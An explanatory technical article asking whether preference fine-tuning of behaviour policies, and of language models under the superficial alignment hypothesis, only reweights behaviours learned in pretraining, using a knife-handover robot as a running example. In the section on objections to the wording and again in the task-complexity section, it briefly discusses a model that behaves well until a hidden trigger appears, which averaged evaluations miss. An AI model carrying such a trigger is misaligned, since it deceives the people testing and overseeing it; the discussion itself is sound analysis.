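# Does Preference Fine-Tuning of Behaviour Policies Only Select Among Pretrained Behaviours?

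## Pretrained behaviour policies and preference fine-tuning

A behaviour policy is a model that maps what a robot or game agent observes to the action it takes next. Developers often train such a policy on recordings of people doing a task, then adjust it using pairs of behaviours in which one is labelled as better. This second step is called preference fine-tuning, and researchers disagree about how much it can change the policy.

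Suppose a robot arm learns to hand a knife to a person from demonstrations in which some people held out the handle and others held out the blade. The trained policy learns to do both, as *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes. A reviewer then compares pairs of rollouts (runs of the policy in its environment) and marks handle-first as better every time. Further training on those marks should make the robot offer the handle more often. This may only change how often the policy chooses each motion it already learned, or it may also produce a motion that no demonstrator showed, such as offering the handle with the blade turned down towards the table. If the blade-first motion stops appearing, it may be gone from the policy or only rare.

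### Behavioural cloning and modes

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning applied to actions. The training data are pairs of an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that a demonstrator took, and training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ so that the demonstrated actions become likely. In symbols, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)]$$

over the demonstrations. The method needs no reward and no trial and error. Many current policies predict a short run of future actions at once, an action chunk, which makes the movement more consistent.

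When many people supply the demonstrations, the same observation is often paired with several different actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to differences in the experts' styles, equally good choices, and factors missing from the observation. It formally defines modes by dividing the demonstrated actions for a given observation into a finite number of sets, with a gap between any two, and calling each set a mode. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for distinct behaviours of high probability, and adds that varied actions need not produce varied trajectories. An arm with spare joints can bend them in many ways while its hand follows the same trajectory, which is what matters for the knife.

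A policy that outputs a single action has trouble when the demonstrated actions have several modes. If training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action, the best prediction is the mean of the demonstrated actions, which can lie in the gap between the modes. *ABC* (2022) gives a very small example in which the demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and 1, and the cloned policy predicted −0.07. If −1 stood for turning the wrist to present a knife's handle and 1 for presenting the blade, the robot would hold the knife out sideways, which nobody had demonstrated. Datres and colleagues give an example from arm control, where two different postures put the hand at the same point, but the posture halfway between them puts it somewhere else.

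### The main types of policy

Policies that output a distribution over actions avoid this averaging. One approach divides each action into buckets and has a transformer, the type of network behind language models, assign a probability to each bucket. Two distant buckets can then both be likely while those between them are not. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained such a policy on 9,875 hours of human play in the video game *Bleeding Edge*. It has 103 million parameters, takes in about three seconds of screen images, and predicts 16 action components, made up of 12 buttons and the four axes of two joysticks, with each axis divided into 11 buckets. The agent had to run from a starting point to one of three jump pads. It reached one in 56% of 1,000 episodes, most often the middle one, which is consistent with the human players' habits. *Diffusion-2BC*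 (2026) notes that buckets reduce precision and can separate dimensions of a movement that should stay coordinated.

A diffusion policy works with continuous actions. During training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a demonstrated action sequence, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts until an action sequence remains. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. From a position where it could go round the block on either side, the policy learned both routes and kept to one of them within each rollout. Predicting whole sequences helps it keep to one route, because a policy that samples each action separately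 may take one action from the left-hand route and the next from the right-hand route, causing jitter.

Flow policies also turn noise into actions, but the network learns a velocity instead of a noise estimate. Training draws a noise vector $z$, picks a point $ta + (1-t)z$ on the straight line between the noise and a demonstrated action $a$, and teaches the network to predict the direction $a - z$. To act, the policy starts from a new noise vector and follows the learned velocity from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine steps. Only the starting noise is random, so if a flow policy has two modes at one observation, that noise determines which one the policy produces.

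A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a model of images and text, which developers then train to output robot actions. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the vision-language model PaliGemma processes the camera images and the instruction, and an action expert generates the movement as a flow policy does. Broad pretraining does not guarantee competence at a particular task. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on putting a red cube on a plate with their own robot arm, and it never succeeded until they had trained it on 100 demonstrations. They started preference fine-tuning from this adapted version. In such a case, the reference policy, against which one measures any change, is the adapted version rather than the original VLA.

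These designs can all represent several modes, but a trained policy does not always have them. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from flow policies at moments where the task allowed more than one choice, including in Push-T, and found that the actions formed a single cluster each time. They also replaced the sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should greatly reduce success if a policy has separate modes. Success on Push-T fell only from 97% to 95%.

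In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same point with balanced data. They paired every Push-T demonstration with its mirror image, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushing were equally common in every training batch, and trained ten diffusion policies. Each policy came to favour one direction, taking it in 97.6% of rollouts on average, and the favoured direction varied between policies. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a denoiser directly from the demonstrations, without training, and it produced both directions about equally often. The diffusion method can therefore represent both directions, and training caused the policies to favour one.

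This is hard to reconcile with what Chi and colleagues saw on Push-T, though the difference may depend on the particular policy and starting position. Either way, a demonstrated behaviour can disappear before anyone collects a preference, so experimenters must check that the pretrained policy had the behaviour before attributing its loss to preference fine-tuning. They have to run the policy repeatedly from the same observation, because a policy that goes left from some positions and right from others looks varied over many starts but may have only one mode at each.

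### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two trajectories, or two segments of trajectories, and a label that says which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Viewers could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. Labelling a pair is easier than giving a demonstration, because the viewer only has to recognise good behaviour. However, *SmoothVLA* (2026) cites the cost of collecting good human preferences on robot trajectories as a reason to generate the comparisons automatically.

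To learn from such labels one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Applied to two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)}$$

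where $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the rewards along the segment. If a handle-first handover earns 3 and a blade-first handover earns 1, the model predicts that people choose handle-first 88% of the time. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues added an assumed 10% chance that the viewer answers at random, since people make some mistakes however large the difference is.

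The sum of rewards may be the wrong quantity to put in the formula. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) consider a task with a reward only at the goal. Two clips that both stop short of the goal have the same total reward, so the model predicts that a viewer is equally likely to prefer either, although a viewer would favour the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. Their version of the formula has the same form but replaces each action's reward with a measure of its shortfall.

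### Two routes from preferences to a policy

In the older, two-stage route, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, so that its scores predict the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts in its environment, the reward model scores the result, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jelley and colleagues built their reward model on top of the game agent's transformer. After training on about 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted the labels of over 90% of held-out comparisons. A program had supplied the labels based on the jump pad reached and the time taken, and human labels would be noisier.

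The direct route omits the reward model. Hejna and colleagues use the reinforcement learning result that, for a certain kind of optimal policy, an action's log-probability is proportional to its advantage, a measure of how good the action is compared with the policy's usual choice. They put the policy's log-probabilities into the preference formula and train the policy until preferred segments score higher than rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), common for language models, is similar but measures each log-probability relative to the reference policy.

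Reinforcement learning keeps generating new rollouts, so a behaviour that appears by chance can earn a high score and become common. Direct training can instead run entirely on a fixed set of old trajectories. Even so, Hejna and colleagues point out that with limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that assign high probability to actions absent from the data. Such behaviour would be new, but no one would have asked for it. Developers can also combine the two approaches by collecting new pairs from the updated policy and training on them directly.

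### KL divergence, support and coverage

Any claim that fine-tuning "only selects" needs a way to compare the policy before and after. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a fine-tuned policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_b \pi(b) \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

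where the sum runs over behaviours $b$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Many methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward during fine-tuning to hold the policy near its starting point.

The support of a policy is the set of behaviours to which it gives any probability above zero. Coverage is how much probability it gives to a behaviour of interest. Invented numbers for the knife robot show how they come apart:

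| Behaviour | Reference policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle-first | 0.600 | 0.950 | 0.049 |
| Blade-first | 0.399 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Lays the knife on the table | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.950 |
| Puts the knife in a sheath first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A is what one would expect from training on "handle-first is better", and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 (with natural logarithms). Policy B mostly lays the knife on the table, and its divergence is 6.4. Both have the same support as the reference policy, so both are reweightings of it. Yet policy B would look new to nearly anyone, because a person who watched 100 rollouts of the reference policy would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing the knife laid on the table even once, and would have needed about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance. No reweighting can make a policy use the sheath, because the reference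 policy gives that behaviour zero probability, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A policy that used the sheath at all would have an infinite KL divergence.

Policies rarely give a behaviour a probability of exactly zero. A transformer over buckets gives every bucket at least a tiny probability, so nearly every behaviour is in its support. Researchers therefore set a threshold. Datres and colleagues count a mode as represented if the policy gives it more than a chosen probability, and Rho and colleagues define a policy's "effective support" as the trajectories whose probability density is at least some small value. The table handover, for example, is missing from the reference policy at a cut-off of 1% but present at 0.05%.

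KL divergence also depends on the order of its two distributions. Given unlimited data, behavioural cloning minimises the divergence with the demonstrations as the first distribution and the policy as the second. This divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for a demonstrated action approaches zero. In principle, the cloned policy therefore reproduces the blade-first motion in proportion to its share of the demonstrations, whether or not anyone wants it.

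### Three answers

The question is whether preference fine-tuning can give a policy new behaviours or only changes how often it shows the ones it already had.

One view is that preference fine-tuning only selects among pretrained behaviours. For language models, this is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. On this view, if the pretrained policy contains no version of the safe handover, training on preference comparisons will not add one. Rho and colleagues partly agree, and describe earlier preference methods as mainly sharpening modes that the policy already represents.

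Others hold that preference fine-tuning can create new behaviours. Rho and colleagues repeated rounds of preference training on a real robot arm, and its maximum lift height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres with no demonstration of the higher lift. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, also without demonstrations. The backflip shows that preferences can produce a new behaviour when the policy explores through reinforcement learning, but not whether they can do so when the policy starts from behaviour cloning and has to stay close to its reference.

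The remaining answer is that findings about language models do not carry over to control. Hejna and colleagues observe that preference training for language models usually treats a whole reply as one decision with one reward, whereas a robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes what it observes next. Pan and colleagues add that a text or image generator should produce varied samples, while a controller needs only an action that works. Jelley and colleagues instead treated the two cases as comparable and applied the language-model training procedure to their game agent stage by stage.

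## The superficial alignment hypothesis in language models

The idea that fine-tuning only selects among pretrained behaviours comes from research on chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, and may repeat a question or add more questions. Developers then train it on example replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning that works much like behavioural cloning. Many developers add preference training afterwards, and researchers call the two steps together alignment or post-training.

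### The hypothesis and the LIMA experiment

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then trains it to use a particular "subdistribution of formats" when replying to people. A base model can write like an encyclopaedia, an advertisement or a forum quarrel, and on this view alignment teaches it to write like a helpful assistant. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should tune a pretrained model "sufficiently".

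To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and replies, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing set of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the replies shared the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model, LIMA, on 300 test prompts with other models, whose replies were collected in April 2023. The workers judged LIMA's reply equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on preferences. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

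In tests on a smaller model, using 16 times as many examples from one source did not raise the ratings, while filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, the share of excellent replies in live dialogue rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They concluded that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and that the added examples only brought out that ability.

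All of this supports the hypothesis indirectly, since a model might also learn something new from a few examples. The fine-tuning also left unwanted behaviour in place. The training set included 13 prompts that called for a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### What changes, token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing base models with their aligned versions. They had the aligned model write a reply, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. Across 1,000 questions, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions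 and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the words that carried the facts rarely changed. The two models differed most at the start of a reply and grew more alike as it went on.

This comparison shows how a base model continues a good reply, but not how likely it is to write one unaided. Suppose the base model gives the chosen token a probability of only 1% at 12 positions in a 200-token reply. Those positions alone reduce the probability of the whole reply to at most one in $10^{24}$. The model is more likely than that to give the same answer in some wording, but two models can agree on most tokens and still differ greatly in the replies they produce.

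Lin and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment, in which they gave the base model a better prompt without changing its weights. The prompt, called URIAL, contained general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI models then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version, which had gone through preference training. The smaller Llama 2 averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47.

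A prompt can therefore elicit assistant-like replies from a strong base model without fine-tuning. However, Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents, the last of which is closest to a behaviour policy. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a related hypothesis about safety training, the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which attributes gains in safety to small changes in the direction of a model's decisions.

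### Objections from scaling and new knowledge

The LIMA tests mostly used open-ended prompts, where tone matters a great deal. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead chose tasks with checkable results: mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples and found that performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ as a power law,

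$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6.

They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Such comparisons can therefore favour a pleasant style over a correct answer, which is a problem for preference training as well as for evaluation.

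The power law counts against the corollary that few examples suffice, but it does not refute the idea that fine-tuning selects among pretrained behaviours. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, it can already produce the solution, and training that raises the rate to one in two may only reweight existing behaviours.

The challenge to the claim about knowledge is more direct. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The base model correctly answered 8% of the direct questions and 12% of the two-step ones. Fine-tuning on the events raised these scores to 65% and 37%. A copy first trained on multi-step questions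 containing no new facts reached 81% and 55% after the same fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, but here the new facts were in the training text. A preference label contains no such text, so it could convey a new fact only if someone other than the model had written the preferred reply. Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left preference training to later work.

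### Objections to the wording

Users of the forum LessWrong criticized how Zhou and colleagues framed and tested the hypothesis. *MetaAI*, a post about LIMA, calls the paper misleading. A commenter on the post complains that Zhou and colleagues ran the 30 safety prompts only on LIMA, so there is no other model's score to compare with its 80%.

*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* calls the hypothesis a bit vague and focuses on the corollary that a few examples suffice. If the hypothesis implies this and a few examples do not suffice, the hypothesis is false. The comment argues that a base model has learned to imitate dishonest and harmful writers as well as honest ones, because the internet contains both. A small set of good replies is as consistent with a deceptive writer who behaves well until some trigger appears as it is with an honest writer, so the examples cannot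 rule out the deceptive one.

The same could happen with the knife robot if every comparison shows a handover to someone standing. The labels would then fit both a robot that always offers the handle and one that offers the blade only to people who are seated. The comment exempts preference training from the argument because, it claims, such training turns the model into something other than a predictor of text, but it gives no experimental evidence. Another reader replied that the hypothesis was never that bad replies would disappear. The critic conceded that "sufficiently" is undefined, and that replying safely 80% of the time might be enough.

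Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis but still holds that post-training mainly draws out what a model already has. It cites higher scores on reasoning tests as evidence that post-training affects more than style. It identifies the main counterargument to its elicitation view as the claim that post-training teaches specific skills.

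### Separating style from reasoning

Measuring how much of alignment is superficial requires a definition of "superficial". In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define it as whatever a base model can gain through changes to its output layer alone. This final layer converts the result of the earlier layers' processing into a score for each possible next token. They count these gains as superficial because the earlier layers, which relate the tokens to one another, stay the same.

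Researchers trained only the output layer of base Llama 2 models to reproduce the next-token probabilities of the chat versions, by minimising the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The altered models gave no unsafe or toxic replies in the tests, matching the chat versions. On average, they recovered 78% of the chat versions' gain in truthfulness, but only 58% of the gain in mathematics. At 7 billion parameters, the base model solved 3.7% of the mathematics problems, the altered model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%.

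In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model simply added up the prices per dozen. The altered model laid out its answer in orderly steps, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for reasoning.

This conclusion depends on how they distinguish superficial changes from deep ones. Their definition would count a change to earlier layers as deep, but such a change might also draw out an ability that the base model already had.

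### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition based on how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to make it perform a task well. This definition does not depend on which part of the model changes.

They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring an output. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

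$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. A program that can use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$ may be far shorter, because the weights do not count towards its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write this second length, the conditional complexity, as $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task.

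The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is high but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low. Such tasks are hard to program from scratch but take only a short program once the model is available.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built many programs and measured their lengths, not counting standard software libraries. Some contained a prompt, some contained examples on which the program first fine-tuned the model, and some contained a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

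They compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A reply with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20. This connects program length to coverage, because examples that are less likely under the pretrained model add more bits to the program.

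They tested three pretrained models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. Some of the programs they found were very short:

| Model and task | Performance reached | Program size |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% correct | 4,358 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) |
| Olmo3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% correct | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
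| Olmo3 7B, English to French | translation score up from 22.63 to 34.43 | 3,992 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) |
| All three, following instructions | best reached by each model | just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |
| SmolLM3, school mathematics | best reached | 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes) |

Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples worked best among medium-length ones, and adapters worked best among the longest. LIMA's few examples and the URIAL prompt are therefore two ways of finding a short program, and they can be compared on the same scale.

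Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best result in mathematics, and one of about 25 million bits for following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no gain. They describe this as a collapse in complexity, because post-training lets a very short program reach the strong performance that pretraining made possible.

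Post-training also improved the best results, raising SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make the same performance easier to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both tasks.

### Which objections the new definition answers

The reformulation largely resolves the objection of vagueness by replacing "knowledge" and "format" with program length and performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between length and performance rather than setting a cut-off for how short a program must be. They answer the power-law objection in the same way, since a model may reach good performance with little added information and still need far more to reach the highest level. They see no reason to limit "superficial" to the output layer,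 as Chen and colleagues do, and they show that retraining this layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate.

The worry about hidden triggers remains under the new definition, because a program's score is an average and a model that misbehaves only on a rare input can still score highly. The definition also does not deal with new facts, because a list of 100 news events is a short program even though the information came from outside the model.

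A preference label that chooses between two behaviours carries at most one bit. If a language model generated both replies from a known random seed, a program could regenerate them and would need to store only the label. A thousand labels would then add at most 1,000 bits to the program, though for a robot it would also have to store what the robot observed. Under the program-length definition, nearly any preference training that succeeds with few labels is therefore superficial, even if it produces a behaviour that nobody had seen the model perform. A short script that moved the robot's arm along a fixed path to the knife's sheath would also count as superficial. We therefore cannot use program length to decide whether a behaviour is new.

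### Three predictions for a behaviour policy

For a behaviour policy, the reference policy takes the place of the base model, and comparisons between rollouts take the place of example replies. If the hypothesis carries over to control, where actions have physical consequences, it makes three testable predictions. Each can fail without the others. For example, a policy might need thousands of comparisons to settle on a behaviour it already had.

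1. Few comparisons suffice. If the robot already offers the handle in a fair share of rollouts, a few hundred comparisons at most should make it do so almost every time, and more should add little. A success rate that kept climbing over many thousands of comparisons would count against this. In a later summary of his language-model experiments, Raghavendra reports that each preference example gives a weaker training signal than a supervised example. He found preference training more efficient when it began from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already taught the right style.

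2. The selected behaviour appears in samples from the reference policy. Experimenters can test this by searching repeated rollouts of the reference policy for the behaviour that the fine-tuned policy later shows. They need to decide beforehand what counts as the same behaviour and how many rollouts to run, since a rare behaviour, like laying the knife on the table, can look new in a small sample.

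3. Preference fine-tuning cannot produce a behaviour that is missing from the reference policy. To test this, experimenters can remove every demonstration of a behaviour, check that the trained policy never shows it, and then train on comparisons that favour it. A single clear success would refute the prediction. A failure would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the training might also have failed through too few comparisons or a poor choice of method.

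## Why preference optimisation can be read as reweighting

A mathematical argument supports the third prediction, that preference fine-tuning cannot produce a behaviour missing from the reference policy. Many preference methods share the objective of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference policy. In the policy that best meets this objective, each behaviour's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

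### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single observation, and let $r(b)$ be the reward for behaviour $b$. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the cost of each unit of KL divergence. With natural logarithms this unit is the nat. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it pursue reward.

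Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, finds the maximum without any reinforcement learning. He first writes out the KL divergence as a sum and moves the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_b \pi(b) \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, \exp(r(b)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominators do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b) \exp(r(b)/\beta)$, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

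$$\pi^*(b) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward.

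Two properties follow directly. If the reference policy gives a behaviour zero probability, $\pi^*$ does too, however large the reward. And for any two behaviours that the reference policy does show,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

so two equally rewarded behaviours keep their old ratio. Suppose the knife robot offers the handle with an overhand grip in 50% of rollouts and with an underhand grip in 10%. If people care only that the handle comes first, the overhand grip should remain five times as common after fine-tuning. The objective gives the policy no reason to drop one of two equally good modes.

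A slight preference can change this when $\beta$ is small. If people choose the overhand grip 51% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts its reward 0.04 above the underhand grip's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of overhand to underhand grips grows by a factor of about 1.5, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it grows by a factor of about 55, and the underhand grip nearly vanishes.

### What it costs to move a mode

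If a mode starts at probability $p$ and earns $g$ more than everything else, the formula reduces to

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{g/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{g/\beta}}$$

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive this for tasks where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The factor $e^{g/\beta}$ multiplies the odds of the mode. A gap of $4\beta$ multiplies them by about 55, which has very different effects depending on where the mode starts:

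| Starting probability | After a reward gap of 4β | Gap needed to reach 95% | KL cost of reaching 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 4.3β | 1.3 nats |
| 1% | 36% | 7.5β | 4.2 nats |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9.9β | 6.4 nats |
| 0% | 0% | no gap is enough | infinite |

The last column is the smallest KL divergence that brings the mode to 95%, which a policy achieves by scaling all the other behaviours down in proportion. For a starting probability $p$ it is

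$$0.95 \log \frac{0.95}{p} + 0.05 \log \frac{0.05}{1-p}$$

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds only about 2.2 nats, so even a one-in-a-million mode would require about 13 nats. In theory, a rare behaviour can therefore become the usual one if the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$, unless its starting probability is exactly zero.

Conversely, any policy with the same support as the reference is optimal for some reward, namely $r(b) = \beta \log(\pi(b)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b))$. Policy B from the first section, which lays the knife on the table 95% of the time, is optimal when the reward for laying it down is about $9.4\beta$ higher than the reward for a handle-first handover. How far the policy moves from the reference therefore depends on the rewards and on $\beta$.

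### The bound and the boundary cases

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, a paper on updating what a language model knows, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) give a short proof of how far the optimum can move. Since $\pi^*$ is the best policy, its score on the objective is at least as high as the reference policy's. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so its score is just its average reward. Rearranging gives

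$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. When a reward gap of $4\beta$ takes a mode from 20% to 93%, the average reward rises by about $2.9\beta$. The bound is then 2.9 nats and the actual divergence about 1.3.

Yamamoto and Kawahara use the bound to argue that preference training changes how a model retrieves its knowledge but leaves the stored knowledge mostly unchanged. Their argument assumes that stored knowledge can change only as much as the model's output distribution does. The argument also weakens as the bound gets larger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bound permits up to 10 nats, which is more than is needed to raise a behaviour's probability from one in ten thousand to 95%.

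Matrenok and colleagues prove that the reference policy is itself the unique optimum if it always fails at a task or always succeeds. If it always succeeds, there is no more reward to gain. If it always fails, every policy with a finite KL divergence from it also always fails, so none of them earns any reward and the reference has the smallest penalty. A reward for putting the knife in a sheath would therefore not change the robot's policy, because its reference policy never does so.

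Their analysis also shows that the optimum never completely removes a behaviour of the reference policy. If a policy gave such a behaviour zero probability, restoring a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ would reduce the KL penalty by roughly $\beta\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the reward lost would be proportional to $\varepsilon$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the reduction in the penalty is larger than the loss of reward. The ideal fine-tuned robot would therefore still offer the blade sometimes, though perhaps extremely rarely.

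Their paper is mainly about sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on solutions that a model already finds readily. They analyse an objective meant to reduce it, which counts a success if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The optimum is still a tilt of the reference policy, but the tilt towards a mode weakens as its success becomes likely. With $\beta = 0.25$, so that a success is worth $4\beta$, and $k = 4$, a 20% mode rises to about 54% under their equation instead of 93%. A 1% mode still reaches about 37%, and a mode at zero stays at zero.

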